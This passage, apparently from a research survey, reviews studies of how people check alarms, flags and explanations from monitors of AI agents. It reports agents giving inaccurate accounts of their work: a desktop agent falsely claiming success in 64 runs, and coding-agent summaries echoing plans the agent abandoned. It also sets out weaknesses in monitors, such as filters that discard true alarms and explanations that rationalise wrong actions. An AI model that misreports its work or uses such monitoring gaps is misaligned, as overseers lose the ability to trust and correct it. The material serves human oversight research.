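Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the whole gain came from two correct answers, and participants accepted just as many wrong answers as before. The time saved on catching errors is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

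The interface's green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday use.

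Earlier work on drones had already shown that people can struggle with too many explanations at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) designed a screen on which several drones explain their decisions, such as flying lower because of mist. In a design exercise, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions in which some of the drones' reports were deliberately made wrong. For example, one drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or validate all of them.

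Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then placed the video frames behind each decision next to its explanation, so that an operator could check the drone without searching the screen. They decided to show the full explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This gives operators less to read, but they would get no detailed explanation when the drone was confident but wrong. Like the browser studies, this work tested how people follow an agent's decisions, not how they judge a monitor's alarms.

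### Judging warnings and flags

A failed software test resembles an alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that the supplied checks missed. In the remaining two, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

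Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Whether an operator can check an alarm may therefore depend on their skill.

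Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail. But every warning the researchers built in was true, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would reject a false one. Participants also felt falsely reassured when the checks raised no warning, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

A warning's effect on later work may be brief. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed, so the pattern needs a larger test.

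*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows, reports a more direct check of flags on agents. An automatic procedure labelled the agents' turns as grounded or ungrounded in the available evidence. Two reviewers then independently judged 60 turns with each label, without knowing the labels. Both confirmed all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 ungrounded labels and the other 30. By the reviewers' judgement, about half of the flags were false alarms.

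The two reviewers agreed on 54 of the 60 flagged turns, which suggests that people can judge flags of this kind consistently when they have the evidence. Agreement may be higher than in normal use, because the sample left out turns whose automatic label remained in dispute. The reviewers also didn't know which turns had a flag, whereas an operator does and may be more inclined to find something wrong.

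Outside work on learned agents, researchers have asked people to judge alarms directly. In *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019), data scientists rated 100 reports for how likely each was to describe a true alarm. The monitor had raised an alarm in 52 of the cases and had not in the other 48. Results were poor on one dataset. This may be because many of the alarms there were false, but the reports could also have made true alarms hard to recognise. It is not possible to tell which from the ratings alone.

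Separating them requires alarms that researchers already know to be true or false. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), 51 people each classified 50 network-security alerts as true or false. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the people, and 43 of the 50 were false for the other 26, which is closer to what an operator would face when bad runs are rare. The median participant took 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert.

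The same design would work for agents, with alarms from runs whose outcomes are known. It could also test whether people can locate a failure and explain it, as *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) set out to do with recordings of robots. In that study, participants first look for the moment of failure. They then see the true moment before explaining what went wrong, so that a wrong guess doesn't spoil the explanation. Three robotics experts grade the explanations. As of October 2026, no published study appears to give people true and false alarms from an agent's runtime monitor, along with the logs and a time limit, and measure how well they tell the true alarms from the false ones.

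### When another model writes the explanation

Some alarms come from rules that a person can read, but alarms from an opaque monitor need a separate explanation. That explanation is faithful if it describes what triggered the alarm.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate systems to detect and explain problems in teams of language-model agents. The detector consists of autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct records of normal runs, and it treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. One autoencoder takes performance data, such as the duration and token count of each agent's work, another takes numerical summaries of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

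After an alarm, a language model reads the log and assigns a category, such as bias or a malicious instruction. The category can also be "benign", which lets the system filter out a false alarm. A second language model uses the category to identify the agent where the problem began and explain how the problem led to the failure.

When a language model explains an alarm from its own reading of the log, the explanation may not match the detector's reason for raising it. If the detector reacted to an unusually long delay, the language model might point to an odd message instead. A person can still check that explanation by looking up the message and deciding whether it is a problem. That may be enough for someone who has to decide whether to stop the run, but an engineer who wants to reduce the detector's false alarms needs to know about the delay.

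The "benign" category also carries a risk, because if the language model wrongly chooses it for a true alarm, the system discards the alarm before anyone can check it. An operator judging such a filter needs to know how many true alarms it removes as well as how many false ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that ranks alarms for human review but leaves the monitor's decisions in force and does not certify even a high-ranked alarm as safe.

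*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests how generated explanations fail. The agent in the study estimates electricity demand on the German grid and adjusts generation. After each step, a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model) explains the agent's action in one sentence.

None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem when the demand readings were deliberately corrupted for ten steps. The explanations were fluent and consistent with the corrupted readings, so a person who compared them with the agent's log would have found no mismatch. Only an independent measurement of demand could have revealed the error.

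In a second test, the agent chose actions in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The language models justified these actions in 80% to 95% of cases, with 20 cases per model. Their explanations were unreliable even under normal conditions, scoring 66% to 78% on a combined measure of quality.

Raval and colleagues treat these failure rates as upper bounds because they asked in their prompt why the agent had chosen the action and discouraged attention to the mathematics. Asking whether the action was right might work better, but they did not test this. The corrupted readings were also off by only about one and a half times the agent's usual error. They made no comparison with a simple statistical detector, so it is unclear whether any monitor would have detected the corruption. The results show that a fluent explanation can be wrong,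 but not how often this would happen with a better prompt or a newer model.

### When the agent reports on itself

A person who checks an alarm may start with the agent's own summary of its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary mentioned about one in 11 of the agent's actions. A language model that read only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log.

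These figures were about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader can't tell from a summary's coverage which sessions deserve a closer look. The figures don't show that agents hide their mistakes, because a summary has to leave out most actions.

Summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely the further its work departed from it. If the refund agent planned to read the policy but skipped it, its summary might still say it had read it. The comparison sorted actions into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't show which individual statements were false.

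The researchers tried to measure false statements by asking a language model whether the log supported each claim. They checked the model on 99 claims and judged 63 of them unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions about how often agents make false claims. The 63 unsupported claims don't give a general rate either, because the researchers chose the sample to cover each of the model's possible verdicts. A monitor that used this model to compare an agent's claims with its log would miss many unsupported ones.

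An agent that fails may not mention any trouble in its final message. Kumar and colleagues found that their desktop agent falsely claimed success in 64 runs and mentioned no obstacle in 61 of them, although the logs of failed runs often showed signs of trouble. An alarm should therefore use logged actions and results as evidence and include the agent's summary only as a claim to test.

### A commercial example

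Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes the company's own monitoring system. Fast statistical models first pick out unusual sessions. A further analysis then classifies each flagged session as a threat or not, with an explanation in ordinary language. A third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The findings appear in Google's security console. Customers have to request access.

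The service covers five kinds of threat: misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources. Some would be easier to check than others. A person can confirm an endless loop by counting repeated calls, but deciding whether an agent has abandoned its role requires knowing what the role allowed.

The analysis of tool calls could supply two of the four parts of a checkable alarm, the step and the evidence. However, the overview doesn't specify the fields of a finding, and it doesn't mention showing the user the other two parts, a baseline and a test that could refute the verdict. It also gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The service analyses sessions separately from the agent's work to avoid slowing the agent down, so a finding about a duplicate refund could arrive after the money has been paid out.

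Before relying on the written explanations, a customer could test whether its own staff accept true findings more often than false ones.
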